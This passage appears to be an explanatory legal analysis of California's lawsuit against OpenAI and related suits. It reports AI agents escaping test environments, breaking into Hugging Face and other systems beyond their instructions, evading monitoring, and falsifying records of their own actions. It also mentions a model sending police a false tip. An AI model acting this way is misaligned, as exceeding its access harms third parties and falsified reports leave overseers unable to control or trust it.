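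Without anything from OpenAI, Bonta could have used Hugging Face's records to describe the attack and could have cited the other intrusions that outsiders had found. He would have had much less evidence of what OpenAI's staff saw beforehand, apart from what unnamed sources told the press, and he would not have had the figure of 80. The case that OpenAI was careless therefore relies heavily on the company's own disclosures, some public and some private.

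### From an assurance to a legal claim

In the allegation about monitoring, for example, the state builds a legal claim from statements it attributes to OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it used "robust monitoring" and test environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out.

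The state contrasts these assurances with its allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI's August account of the warning signs in May and June supports this allegation. NPR reports that the company also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

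California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. To establish this part of the claim, the Attorney General only has to prove that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people about how it supervised its tests. The Attorney General does not need to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the assurances and lost money.

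A lot will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances, which the state paraphrases without dates in the opening paragraphs. The state will have to show that each statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, and that it covered internal research as well as finished products. Courts often treat a vague claim, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as opinion. "Constant oversight" is easier to test, because a period when nobody was watching would contradict it. OpenAI could reply that a monitoring tool flagged the activity in June and that staff looked into it. On that view, the company had oversight, but its staff made a bad decision.

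Changes in OpenAI's account could also cause the company problems. Its July notice credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The state writes that OpenAI now claims it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Both versions could be true if the security team noticed something odd but did not understand it. A lawyer for the state would still want to ask the people who wrote the July notice what they knew.

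### The public nuisance claim

The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely. It cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

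The damage so far has been much smaller than that. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. The complaint includes other intrusions, such as agents accessing non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Even so, Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the risk of a much worse incident is enough to make the testing a nuisance.

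In court, California can present OpenAI's own description of the attack as the company's agreement that the danger is real. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI wrote this to explain why it and others needed stronger defences.

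The two sides disagree most about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". He can point out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that its staff had seen agents escape weeks earlier. OpenAI has presented the attack as unprecedented. KQED notes that the agents had instructions to hack but not to break into another company's servers. They also used a previously unknown vulnerability, which nobody could have fixed in advance. But developers isolate and monitor their agents because they can't predict every flaw, so the state has the stronger argument if the warning signs were as clear as OpenAI's August report suggests.

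### OpenAI's reply and the remedies

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit seemed to target his company alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address the problem. He listed its technical and independent reports as part of that effort, including some that the state uses against the company.

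Pusateri has a point about consistency. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own systems. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the November suit names only OpenAI. Still, the argument is a weak legal defence, because a company cannot excuse a misleading statement by showing that its competitors had similar accidents. And if every major developer knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

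California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state has left room to add up to 100 others. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained unlawfully and give up its profits from the conduct.

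Court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI promised much the same in August, when it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. OpenAI can change those promises whenever it likes, but violating a court order could lead to further penalties.

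No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November, and there is no record of a ruling by early December. A ruling by then would be surprising, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served.

### Why the suit is not an SB 53 case

The complaint's caption, which lists the parties and the laws the state is suing under, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, and news reports describe only those two claims.

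California could still argue within its first claim that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and so lets the state pursue violations of other laws. But the state is seeking penalties only under the Unfair Competition Law. One violation of SB 53 can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law at $2,500 each. If Bonta had thought he had a strong case under SB 53, he would have had a good reason to ask for its penalties too.

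He would have faced obstacles under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so he could hardly sue OpenAI for failing to report it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework, so a misleading statement about how well OpenAI isolates its tests would not necessarily violate it. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive statements on any subject.

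OpenAI's framework would have been a more promising basis for a claim. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, which must cover the risks of using models inside the company. If OpenAI promised in the framework to contain and monitor its internal models and then did not, it broke the law, even if no one was hurt. The state's allegation about "internal policies" is close to this claim, but to prove a violation of SB 53, the state would have to identify a particular promise in the published framework and show that OpenAI broke it.

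Bonta's office had also not mentioned SB 53 when it announced the subpoena. It said then that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, and it named two that it was ready to enforce once they took effect: one on companion chatbots for children and one on toys with chatbots.

SB 53 may still make this kind of lawsuit easier. It requires developers to publish safety statements that they might otherwise have kept vague or not made, and an attorney general can use older laws against any that turn out to be misleading. But SB 53 did not require the disclosures that mattered most in the California case. OpenAI published its incident reports voluntarily and gave the figure of 80 to investigators.

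The broader law OpenAI proposed in August would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met this definition, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. A reporting duty based on the same definition would therefore have made more difference to incidents OpenAI had not made public, at least those involving someone else's systems.

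### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, nine months before Bonta sued, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group based its accusation on a comparison of what OpenAI had promised in its safety framework with what it appeared to have done before the release, not on an accident involving the model.

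According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which is itself a violation of SB 53.

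OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework. It also admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in a statement.

This defence raises a difficult problem for SB 53 because developers write the rules they must follow. If a company can decide what an unclear rule means when the rule becomes inconvenient, the duty to follow the framework does little to constrain it. But punishing companies for breaking unclear promises in good faith would give them another reason to promise less. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. OpenAI should have published one if its statement changed what the framework required. If the statement only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI should be able to show this from earlier drafts or from how it had treated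 other models.

The Midas Project's case is also limited because the group could see only what OpenAI had published, and a company may have safeguards it has not described. The Attorney General could use a subpoena to find out. Only he can sue under SB 53, so the group could do little more than publicize its accusation and hope he would act.

There is no public record that he did, or that any state official answered the accusation. There is therefore still no official answer on who decides what a developer's framework means under SB 53. If Bonta had brought a case at that point, OpenAI's documents would very likely have been decisive, because the argument needed no other evidence to get started.

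Five months later, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions, which is the sort of deception the safeguards at issue are meant to prevent. Those agents ran on other models, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe to release, but it does show why the group thought the promise was worth enforcing.

A private plaintiff in Hawaii had earlier asked a court to hold OpenAI to its published commitments. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, the plaintiff describes wanting OpenAI's products paused in the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called necessary. These included restoring a commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, and carrying out its own safety framework. The suit's claims included public nuisance. Members of the public have difficulty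 enforcing a voluntary commitment because the company usually owes them no contractual duty to keep it.

### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, four days before California sued, four civil-society groups filed a much broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Like Bonta, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but they are asking only for a court order, not money.

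California argues that OpenAI's reassurances to the public were false, whereas the groups in the other case argue that the developers have been telling the truth about how dangerous their technology is. The groups write in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that "Defendants are not wrong", and conclude that the companies must be stopped because they cannot control what they are building.

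The groups rely mostly on executives' remarks in their opening paragraphs. They cite Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These remarks show that the companies' leaders took the danger seriously, but some are more than ten years old, and they contain almost nothing about what a particular model can do or which safeguard failed. A system card would be more useful evidence on those two points.

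The most formal document the lawsuits quote is Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing. In an amendment filed on 10 November, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful. It also had a reason to list every serious risk, however unlikely, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. The passage is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thought such a catastrophe was possible, but weak evidence of how likely the company thought it was.

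The groups also cite developers' documents at second hand. They quote a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of human-level AI from an article in Fortune, and they rely on an ABC News report to describe the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The opening paragraphs do not cite Anthropic's incident report, although Anthropic disclosed the incident and the police learned about it from the company. The only OpenAI publication the groups cite directly there is a guide for businesses, which they use only to define an AI agent.

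Unlike Bonta, the four advocacy groups have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private parties. They may find that difficult, and even if they succeed, they will have to persuade a judge to restrain five companies over harms that have mostly not happened yet. There is no record of a ruling in this case either.

### The other states' suits

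At least eight states were suing OpenAI by the time California did, according to the Associated Press. Their cases are mainly about users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

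These harms are further from what a safety framework covers, which is mainly weapons, hacking and loss of control. Users' conversations with the chatbot are likely to be better evidence than the company's documents. OpenAI's publications could still matter if a state shows that the company described a protection that did not work, or knew about a danger and did not warn people.

Florida sued earlier, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its complaint is more than 80 pages long and has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It names Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI pursued profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", so, like California, it needs evidence of what people at the company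 knew.

Some of that evidence concerns the testing of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model in one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If this is true, it affects how far anyone should trust the test results. A system card's readers can see what a company tested and found, but usually not whether the staff thought they had enough time, so the allegation gives a court good reason to look at internal messages as well as published results.

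British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Better system cards would not have addressed this alleged failure, because system cards describe models rather than individual users.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has since applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. He had done so by early October, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This request is closer to what California wants. There is no record of a court granting the injunction. If one did, OpenAI could no longer decide for itself whether to allow outside scrutiny, as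 it did when it invited METR and Redwood to investigate the July attack.
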